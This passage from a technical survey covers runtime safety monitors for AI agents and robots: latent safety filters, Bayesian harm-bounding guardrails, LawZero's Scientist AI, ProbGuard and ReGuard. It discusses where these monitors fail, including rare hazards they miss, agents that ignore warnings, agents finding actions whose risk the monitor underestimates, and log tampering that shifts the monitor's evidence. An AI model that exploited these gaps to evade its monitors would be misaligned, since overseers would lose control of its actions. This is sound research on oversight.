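Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculated how far true safety can fall when that second condition fails. A fiber is the set of real states that the encoder maps to one latent state. The fiber defect is the largest amount by which a state's true safety can fall below that of a chosen reference state on the same fiber. If the barrier does not overstate safety at the reference states, true safety stays above −(sγ/r + D), where D is the largest defect. Improving the latent model reduces sγ/r but not D.

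Their clearest example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the center. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. Because the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, the latent model loses no accuracy. The researchers simulated two runs with the same pole motion. In the first, the cart started at rest in the center and left the track after 9.0 s. In the second, it started 1.5 m to the side, already moving outward, and left the track after 1.8 s, at the opposite end from the first. The latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout.

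A monitor that reads only the latent states and the actions cannot distinguish these two runs, however long it observes them. This rules out all three margins above, including the one based on observed error. A finite margin can still cover a hidden quantity that tends to decay on its own, because its effect on safety is limited. If the quantity can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows, no margin is large enough.

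The obvious remedy is to make the encoder keep the missing quantity. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 encoders for the cart in the ordinary way and 30 with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. On a scale where safety is 1 at the center of the track and 0 at its ends, the median estimated defect was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for those with the extra requirement. The latent model's error was somewhat larger on average for the encoders that kept the position, so it was no guide to which encoders were better.

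After both margins were subtracted, the filter could still classify some region as safe with 29 of the 30 improved encoders, but with none of the 29 ordinary encoders that passed a basic driving test. These results are estimates from samples, so they can show that an encoder is bad but can't prove that one is good. They are also a poor guide to how the carts behaved, since 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track.

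Information can also be missing from the sensor data before the encoder processes it. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a hot plate, where ordinary color images showed the burn only after the robot had left the plate. A filter trained on those images stopped the robot on the plate, so the burn stayed out of view while the robot overheated. A filter that also had thermal images made the robot speed up and leave the plate.

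### How many safe actions a poor latent state costs

The fiber defect is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the true state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian replace it with overlap, which engineers can count from recorded actions. They sort the actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken from similar latent states. Overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

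Suppose there are 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B and C to stop every hazard, which means refusing 40 safe actions, an overlap of 40%. By the theorem, no filter of this kind can stop all the recorded hazards and refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap. The proof applies the same count to any number of cells. If the designer accepts the two hazards in B, refusals of safe actions drop to 10%.

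The overlap depends on how finely the engineers divide the cells, and a trained classifier can do better by distinguishing actions within a cell. But even a perfect classifier has to give the same answer to two situations with the same latent state and action.

Mootz and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A randomly placed block was visible to the camera but absent from the ball's position and speed readings. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterward. The researchers compared three filters that put the safety information in different places. The first used the latent state of the planner's world model, which had learned to predict without safety labels. The second used a world model trained on the safety labels as well. The third had its own small encoder, trained only on the labels.

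They calibrated all three for a miss rate of δ = 2%, with a hazard from each of 598 recorded runs:

| | Planner's latent state | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

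The filter on the planner's latent state met its 2% target but still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. This was possible because most hazards were walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position. The two rates imply that block hazards were at most about an eighth of the total. The 2% target is an average that weights each kind of hazard by how often it occurred in the recordings, so a filter can meet it while accepting many hazards of a rare kind.

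To confirm the cause, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state rejected the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The images showed the block, but the planner's encoder had discarded almost all information about it. The filter that used the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

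Engineers could calibrate on block hazards alone, and 49 such hazards would be enough for a 2% target. But a filter that cannot detect the block's position would have to meet that target by refusing nearly every action that might be dangerous for some position of the block. Tightening the overall target also makes the filters refuse more safe actions. At δ = 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent state refused 67% of safe actions, while the one with the separate encoder refused 28%.

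When the planner drove the ball, it reached as many goals with the separate encoder's filter as with no filter. The share of episodes that ended against a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended against the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, 1% or less, but mostly because they stopped the ball before it had gone far.

The results come from one maze and one type of world model. The separate encoder can keep only information that the camera captures, and it learned to keep information about the block because the labels included collisions with it. The 2% guarantee covered random actions like those in the recordings, but not the actions the planner chose. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to those actions to future work.

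## A Bayesian guardrail that heeds the most cautious plausible theory

Each filter in the previous section relied on one learned world model and tried to estimate how far to trust it. A monitor could instead keep many models, weigh each by the evidence, and refuse an action if any still-plausible model predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a monitor could guarantee.

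### Theories, priors and posteriors

A theory here is a complete probabilistic world model that gives, for any situation, the probability of each possible next observation and the probability of harm. Before any data arrive, the monitor's designers assign each theory a prior probability. After each observation, the monitor multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which yields the posterior probabilities. For example, if two theories start out equally probable, and one gave a test restore a 90% chance of success while the other gave it 30%, a success changes their probabilities to 75% and 25%.

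Suppose the agent from the first section proposes to delete a storage volume, and the monitor has three theories about the backups:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that deletion destroys the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| A: backups work as recorded | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B: backups are occasionally corrupt | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C: the backup job writes empty files and logs success | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The usual Bayesian estimate of the risk is the posterior-weighted average, about 1.2%. With a risk limit of 5%, the monitor would approve, even though the real risk is 90% if C is true.

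Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the monitor averages the theories' predictions, the wrong theories may outweigh the right one. Relying on whichever theory predicts the most harm is always safe, but a large enough set of theories will include one that predicts disaster from any action. The monitor therefore needs a rule for which theories to consider.

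### When observations are independent

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A theorem published by Joseph Doob in 1949 then shows that if the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. After some finite number of observations, the true theory becomes and remains the most probable.

From then on, the monitor can multiply each theory's posterior by its harm probability and pick the theory with the largest product. That theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the monitor picks C and puts the risk at 90%.

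The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by an amount that depends on how much their predictions differ. If backups really fail once in 1,000 times, but would fail once in 100 under the rival theory, it takes about 680 checked backups to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Theories that differ only about rare events take a long time to tell apart, and those events are often the ones that matter for safety.

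### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent's observations are not independent, because the agent chooses what to look at and its actions change what comes next. The true theory's posterior may therefore never approach 1, but Bengio and colleagues show that it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ (their Proposition 4.2).

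The reason is that evidence against the true theory is exactly as rare as it is misleading. Suppose the true theory and one rival each start with probability 0.5. A check has a 20% chance of failing under the true theory and a 50% chance under the rival. A failure lowers the true theory's posterior to 2/7, and a pass raises it to 8/13. The reciprocal of that posterior starts at 2. It rises to 3.5 with probability 0.2 and falls to 1.625 with probability 0.8, so its expected value stays at 2.

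The average of the reciprocal likewise never rises at any step, however many theories there are. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity of this kind has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the chance were higher, someone could buy a stock that behaved this way, sell it when it reached that value, and profit on average, even though its expected price never rises.

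The limit is close to the best possible. For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives the first observation a 10% chance, while a rival with the remaining 0.9 gives it a 100% chance. That observation lowers the true theory's posterior to 1.1%, where it stays if the two theories make the same predictions from then on.

A first bound on harm follows directly (Proposition 4.3). With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

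true harm probability ≤ largest value of (posterior × harm probability) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

Suppose the true theory's prior is at least 0.1 and δ is 0.1. The largest product in the example is 0.009, so the bound is 0.009/0.01, or 90%. This bound is weak because the division can push it above 100%, where it is uninformative.

### Which theories count as plausible

The stronger bound first removes the implausible theories. The monitor ranks all theories by posterior, from highest to lowest, and keeps the n-th one if

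P(n) ≥ α × (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n))

P(n) is the theory's posterior, and the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. At α = 1 only the top theory remains, except in special cases, and a smaller α lets in more. The set is finite for any α above zero.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step (Proposition 4.4). This follows from the earlier result because the sum in the formula never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. The true harm probability is then no higher than the highest harm probability under any theory in the set (Proposition 4.5). The monitor rejects an action if the harm probability under any of these theories is above the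 limit.

For the three theories about the backups, with α set just below its permitted maximum, the two bounds are:

| Lowest prior the true theory may have | δ | Weak bound | Bound from the plausible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 900% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30% | 2% |

In the last row C drops out. If C were true, the chance of its posterior falling from at least 0.3 to 0.01 would be at most 1 in 30. With a prior of 0.1, a fall to 0.01 has a chance of up to 1 in 10, which is too high to ignore at δ = 0.1. The bound therefore jumps between 2% and 90% depending on whether one improbable theory is included.

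### What the gap buys and costs

The average of 1.2% is the right estimate if the priors are right. The bounds hold whichever theory is true, as long as its prior was not too small, so they protect against a badly chosen prior. If the designers had given C a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same evidence would leave C with a probability of about 8% and the average risk at almost 8%, which is above the limit. The averaging monitor would then refuse a deletion that it approved under the original prior. The cautious monitor refuses in both cases.

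The guarantee also covers every step at once, whereas the adaptive rule in the previous section bounded only a long-run average.

The drawback of this guardrail is its conservatism. If the posteriors in the example are accurate, about 12 of 1,000 such deletions would destroy the only copy. The cautious monitor stops them by refusing all 1,000, including about 988 harmless ones.

More evidence can reduce this overcaution without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the monitor requests a test restore, which has a 99% chance of succeeding under A and B but only 1% under C. If the restore succeeds, C's posterior falls to about 0.01%, and C drops out of the plausible set. The bound then falls to 2%, and the deletion can go ahead. The weak bound would still be 18% because of B alone.

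### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms (a "bandit"). Each arm has ten features, randomly on or off, that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten on-or-off values determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists defines a theory, and all theories start with equal priors. The agent favors arms that it expects to give high rewards.

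If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, and an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion on half its pulls. Seeking higher rewards therefore increases the risk of harm, as seeking profit sometimes does. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

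The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails: the rule for independent data, the plausible-set rule, the ordinary average, and a "cheating" guardrail that knew the true theory. They varied the risk limit and, for the plausible-set rule, also α.

The plausible-set guardrail refused almost every action when α was near zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was near 1, it refused few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the plausible-set guardrail with α near zero, although the data here were not independent.

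This is a weak result for the cautious rule. The true theory's prior was 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 90% confidence requires an α below about 0.0001, where the guardrail appears to have refused nearly everything. At the settings where the agent could still earn rewards, the guarantee provided little or no assurance, and the rule had no consistent advantage over averaging.

In a separate run without a guardrail, the researchers checked how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low at those values, and the good overall rate came from less dangerous actions. The maze filter in the previous section similarly met its overall target while missing a rare kind of hazard.

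Even the guardrail with the true world model often let the agent die when the risk limit was 10%. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull. Any monitor that judges actions one at a time has this problem, however good its world model is.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bengio and colleagues present their work as part of "guaranteed safe AI", a program that David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024 for building systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The program has three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks an action or policy against the specification. In the Bayesian guardrail, the weighted list of theories is the world model, and the verifier uses the risk bound. Bengio and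 colleagues take the specification as given. The program allows guarantees that are probabilistic or hold only in the limit. It is still an open question whether anyone can carry out the program for a general-purpose agent.

The bounds are guaranteed only if the true theory is among those the monitor considers. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin and a monitor that considers only two theories, for instance that the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The posterior never settles. After 10,000 tosses, one side is typically ahead by about 100, which gives one of the two wrong theories odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1. Later the other side will lead by as much, and the odds will reverse. Most of the time, the monitor is nearly certain of a wrong theory.

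Robust control also assumes that the real system lies within a stated set, but that set is a continuous range around a model, while the guardrail's set is a list of exact theories. The same proof gives a weaker guarantee for a theory that is nearly true. With each observation, the guaranteed minimum for that theory's posterior shrinks by the factor by which the theory underestimates the observation's probability. If the theory gives each observation 0.1% too little probability, the minimum falls by about 10% after 100 observations but by more than 99.99% after 10,000. The theory's harm estimate must also be close to the truth for the bound to be useful.

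A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one but gives it a lower prior. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. Almost any theory that the data have not flatly contradicted then counts as plausible. One of them might hold that all deletions so far were safe but the next will be a disaster, and no record of past deletions can refute it. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior could help.

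Computing the posteriors is also difficult. A program can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but not every possible account of a company's servers. The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate them. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* presents it as an advantage that these estimates can approach the exact posteriors as computing power grows, even without more data. However, approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The bounds also don't account for the network's errors, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

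Finally, every theory must be able to assign a probability to harm. If the definition of harm is ambiguous, different theories can include different readings of it, which gives the cautious rule an advantage. Suppose harm means lost data in one theory and a loss recorded in the log in another. As long as the log is accurate, no observation can distinguish the two. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the first theory, the monitor can block the first attempt. Once tampering has succeeded, the evidence starts to favor the theory that defines harm by the log.

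### Checking the assumption from inside

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that the central assumption is circular. To confirm that the list contains the true theory, someone would have to establish that the monitor's world model is adequate for everything relevant to harm, and a safety guarantee was supposed to make that unnecessary. The note accepts that the theorems are sound and that the paper states the assumption openly. (The forum's automated screening rejected the note under a rule against text written with language models, so it has little standing as a source, but the argument can be judged on its merits.)

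The 2024 paper lists the assumption that one of the theories is correct among its open problems. It proposes, but does not derive, bounds that need only partial explanations of the world, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption but defend it by making the list of theories enormous. Their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific model.

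This makes it more believable that the true theory is on the list, but it also leads to the very small priors described above. Those small priors matter less in the 2026 paper, because its guardrail no longer uses the most cautious theory.

The charge of circularity seems too strong to me as a matter of logic, and too weak as a matter of practice.

The guarantee requires only that the list include the true theory; no one has to know which one it is. Data can also show that the list is inadequate, for instance when every theory on it keeps predicting poorly. But good predictions so far cannot show that the list covers a hazard that has never occurred, and a monitor needs the guarantee most for such hazards.

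### LawZero's Scientist AI

The 2026 paper is a safety case for the Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio. The system's core is a predictor that estimates the probability of any statement in natural language. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two main ingredients. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which should keep the predictor from acquiring goals.

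The guardrail uses the predictor's posterior average to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by a set factor or more. Assuming that keeping the volume carries a 0.1% risk, deleting it would multiply the odds of harm by about 12 under the posterior average and by about 9,000 under theory C alone. The design assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a conservative default action instead.

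The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. The bound is the product of two numbers, the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error and how much training can increase that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that the first is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If the guardrail wrongly passes each turn with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that it passes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, which matters because a single blind spot for one kind of manipulation could produce all 10,000 errors.

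The safety case offers less than the 2024 bounds for a monitor whose world model may be wrong. It measures danger against the exact posterior, so a predictor that perfectly matches a mistaken posterior can count as safe. It does not cover mistakes that come only from too little data. Designers must separately check or assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep total risk acceptable over a whole deployment, since many small permitted risks can add up, as they did for the bandit.

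LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the system as suited to monitoring frontier AI agents and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. None of the papers listed on LawZero's *Research* page tests a working monitor, so the main experimental evidence for the cautious rule is the ten-armed bandit experiment.

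## Monitors learned from the recorded outcomes of agents' actions

The Bayesian guardrail needs a list of theories that includes the true one. A monitor can instead learn from records of what agents did and what happened next. Its safety margin then has to allow for events that happen to be missing from the records.

### From recorded runs to a probability

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, first called Pro2Guard, for agents built on language models. The monitor starts from a safety rule, for example that a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen beyond a set time while the stove is on. This rule depends on whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. The software represents each moment of a run by only these three yes-or-no answers, which together form a symbolic state.

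It then counts how often each state followed another in the recorded runs. Dividing each count by the number of visits to the earlier state gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

Suppose the robot was in the kitchen with the stove on 100 times. It then turned the stove off 70 times, which ended the danger, and walked out 30 times. After walking out, it came back in time in half the cases. If *r* is the risk of breaking the rule from the kitchen, then

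r = 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5r)

because a robot that comes back faces the same risk again. This gives r ≈ 18%, so the probability of staying safe is 82% in the kitchen and 41% once the robot has left.

ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. At θ = 0.9 it would act while the robot is still in the kitchen, and at θ = 0.5 only after the robot has left. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, though the agent can ignore the warning.

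### Tests on the road and in the home

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They learned a chain from 30 runs of each scenario, then measured how long before a violation the alarm sounded:

| Violation | Warning at θ = 0.3 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.7 |
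|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Not stopping for a red light, case 1 | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Same, case 2 | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Same, case 3 | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| Collision, case 1 | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Collision, case 2 | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
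| **False alarms on safe runs** | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warnings, at θ = 0.7, are worthless because the alarm also sounded on every safe run. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. The safe runs covered only six scenarios, so if each counts as one independent case, the true false-alarm rate at θ = 0.3 could still be as high as 39%.

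The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. The training runs may also have contributed. Their scenarios came from a tool for generating traffic violations, so a chain learned from them could overstate the risk of ordinary driving.

The household test used simulated tasks and an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

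| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 cut unsafe runs by 94% but also cut completed tasks by 82%. Warning the agent cut unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%. Warning also did better on both measures than halting at θ = 0.5, so a false alarm does much less harm when the agent can respond by changing its plan. But one run in seven still ended unsafely with warnings, and a warning does not protect against an agent that ignores it.

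### How many runs are enough

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also work out how many runs it takes to be 95% confident that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. The driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 runs, and the household tasks need 530 to about 100,000. They acknowledge that their experiments used 30, so this level of confidence does not apply to the results above.

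An error of 0.1 is also large for a safety threshold, because the monitor would have to require a calculated probability of 1 to guarantee that the true probability is at least 0.9. Estimating a yes-or-no frequency to within 0.1 takes up to 185 cases, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes up to about 18,400.

The household figures are higher because they come with a stronger guarantee, which covers many safety properties at once. This guarantee relies on smoothing, which adds one to the count of every transition that designers consider possible, so that none gets an estimated probability of zero. For driving, the guarantee would take an impractical number of runs, because a car stays in the same symbolic state for more than 99.9% of steps and tiny errors in the estimated probabilities add up over those steps. If a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing and a 2 in 100,000 chance of finishing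 its maneuver at each step, its eventual crash risk is one in three. If the estimated chance of crashing is off by 1 in 100,000, the calculated risk becomes zero or one half. For driving, the researchers therefore used plain frequencies, which treat any transition missing from the records as impossible.

Both guarantees assume that the symbolic state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A robot ordered to fetch something from the garden is more likely to leave the kitchen, but its orders are not among the three facts. More runs would give a more precise average over robots with and without such orders, but that average would still be wrong for both groups.

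### A margin for transitions nobody has seen

If an event did not occur in *n* cases, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and it also gave the earlier 1% limit for the 300 deletions. Suppose an agent has visited a state 1,000 times without ever taking a dangerous transition. The transition's probability may still be as high as 0.3%, and the risk over 100 further visits may be as high as 26%. Estimating the probability from plain frequencies gives a risk of zero. Smoothing gives about 9.5% if the state has two possible successors, which provides some margin but much less than the 95% limit. Lowering the limit for 100 visits to 1% would take about 30,000 visits without the event.

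The rule also assumes that visits are independent. Apollo's monitor records a state every 0.1 s, so 1,000 visits could come from 100 seconds at a single red light and be closer to one independent observation than to a thousand.

An interval Markov chain builds this kind of margin into the model. Each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the values chosen for the transitions out of each state must add up to 1 (*Parametric Verification*, 2019). The monitor then calculates the lowest probability of staying safe across all permitted choices of values. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the more general case in which an agent also chooses actions. The standard algorithms for ordinary Markov models still work in that case, with an added search for the worst values.

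For example, suppose that in 1,000 visits to a working state, an agent finished its task 20 times, caused harm 0 times and otherwise carried on. The plain estimate of eventual harm is zero. At 95% confidence for each range, the chance of finishing per step lies between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the chance of harm between 0 and 0.3%. The worst case combines the slowest finish with the most harm:

0.3 / (0.3 + 1.2) = 20%

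A monitor that requires a 90% probability of safety would therefore intervene, even though the agent has never caused harm in this state. If the agent kept finishing at the same rate and still caused no harm, the worst-case probability of harm would fall below 10% after about 2,000 visits.

The result depends heavily on how engineers calculate the ranges. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a general formula that extends each estimate by

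√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

in both directions, where *N* is the number of visits and γ is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 visits and γ = 5%, this is 4.3 percentage points, about fourteen times the rule-of-three limit. The range for finishing then reaches down to zero. In the worst case the agent never finishes, and the risk of eventual harm is 100%. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) recommends formulas designed for yes-or-no counts, such as the Wilson interval, which are much tighter. For a transition never seen in 1,000 visits, the Wilson interval gives an upper limit of about 0.5%.

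Engineers also have to divide the permitted error among all the unknown transitions if they want every range to be right at once. Dividing the 5% among 20 transitions doubles the limit for an unseen transition from 0.3% to 0.6% and raises the possible risk over 100 visits from 26% to 45%.

If the range for a transition's probability includes zero, the transition may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that such ranges make it harder to check rules about the order of events or about what must eventually happen, and gives algorithms for this case. *Robust Anytime Learning* avoids the difficulty by keeping every lower limit slightly above zero, which is sound only if designers know which transitions are possible.

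ProbGuard reads its symbolic state directly, but some facts are hidden, such as whether a backup exists. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses interval models in which the monitor must infer the state from observations such as log entries. The ranges cover the starting state and the transitions, but the model treats the link between states and observations as known. If missing backups are logged as complete more often than the model assumes, wider transition ranges would not correct the error.

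### When the counts expire

ProbGuard's developers collect all runs before deployment, and the monitor does not update its counts afterward. The counts describe the agent and its surroundings together, so if the company that runs the agent switches to a new language model, the probability of leaving the kitchen changes even if the kitchen stays the same. A software update that changes what a command does can also change the probabilities.

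In principle, the old counts then provide no certain information about the new system, and the range for an unseen transition goes back to 0–100%. After 50 visits by the new version without an incident, the upper limit is about 6%. Adding the 1,000 old visits would lower it to 0.3%, but only if we assume that the change did not affect this transition.

The interval methods for decision processes count outcomes separately for each action, so more of their data remains valid when the agent changes. For example, a record of what happened after a particular delete command can still apply when a new agent issues that command, provided that the software is the same and the state captures what affects the outcome. ProbGuard's chain does not separate actions, so a new agent invalidates all of it. ProbGuard's warnings also change how the agent behaves, and the recorded runs do not reflect this change.

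### Training a monitor and its fallback together

ProbGuard estimates what will happen if the agent continues as usual. Pandya and colleagues instead train a monitor to predict whether a fallback could still prevent harm after the agent takes the proposed action, much as the F-16's system checks whether its pull-up would still clear the ground.

The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model (Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) that reads a text description of the situation. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting to the results. The training signal is the distance to failure, in meters or dollars. Like the robots' latent safety filters, ReGuard estimates the smallest distance to failure that each action would eventually lead to. If an action's estimate is negative, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. One set of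 training runs therefore produces both the monitor and the fallback.

In the driving test, the model had to steer a simulated car moving at constant speed past two obstacles, choosing left, right or straight at each step. When ReGuard's fallback did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A comparison controller that received the exact state instead of text reached the goal in 85%. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting and without special training, reached the goal in 40%, though this is weak evidence about current models.

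As a monitor, ReGuard almost never refused an action that was still safe, with a conservatism of 1%. But it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover. A margin could help, for instance by requiring an estimate of at least half a meter instead of zero, although they report no test of this in driving.

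ReGuard guarded three driving agents of different sizes without retraining, and all three reached the goal most often with its help. The researchers compared it with a monitor trained to predict only whether the next step would cause a collision. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded by ending the simulation, which is impossible with a moving car. Giving it a fallback barely improved the success rate. One fallback reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove all the time, but it helped little here because the monitor switched to it too late.

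The shopping test shows how a failure can become unavoidable before anything looks wrong. An agent had a $50 budget, a cart worth $469.89 and five chances to remove an item. An unguarded agent first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The total fell each time, but with four items left and two removals remaining, the lowest total it could still reach was $50.99, because the two cheapest items cost $34.00 and $16.99. The agent ended at $118.98, while ReGuard got the same cart down to $40.94.

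ReGuard met the budget for seven of the eight starting carts, and the untrained version of the same model met it for five. GPT-4o also met it for seven, without any training for the task. With so few carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that the training helped.

In the driver-assistance test, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the driver. When ReGuard stepped in only at dangerous moments, the share of successful drives rose from 45% to 64%. With a driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of drives still failed. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured persuasion rather than prediction. The training signal measured only where the car went and included no penalty for exaggerating the danger, which would be a problem in a product that people have to trust.

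### One estimate of the state

Pandya and colleagues treat a text description as if it identified one real situation, although it can fit several. In a footnote, they defer to existing minimax theory for a version robust to this ambiguity, in which the monitor judges each action by its worst result across all the possible situations.

The difference hardly matters in their driving test, where the text gives distances to the centimeter. It would matter for a $45 cart with shipping of $3 to $8. If shipping is estimated at $4, the order comes to $49, which is within budget, but it could cost as much as $53, which is not. Their equations also average over what the agent might observe next. If an action has a 95% chance of leaving $20 to spare and a 5% chance of overspending by $30, the average is still $17.50 under budget.

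ReGuard has no formal guarantee. Its estimates come from a neural network, so there are no counts from which to calculate a range. The researchers suggest that conformal calibration could provide a guarantee after training.

### Records of failure or a place to fail

ProbGuard learned from 30 runs per task. This worked as well as it did partly because the unguarded household agent failed 41% of the time, which gives about 12 failures in 30 runs. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 30 runs have a 97% chance of containing no failures, and collecting 12 would take around 12,000 runs. Outside a simulator, each of those failures would also do real damage. The method therefore suits frequent, minor failures better than rare, serious ones.

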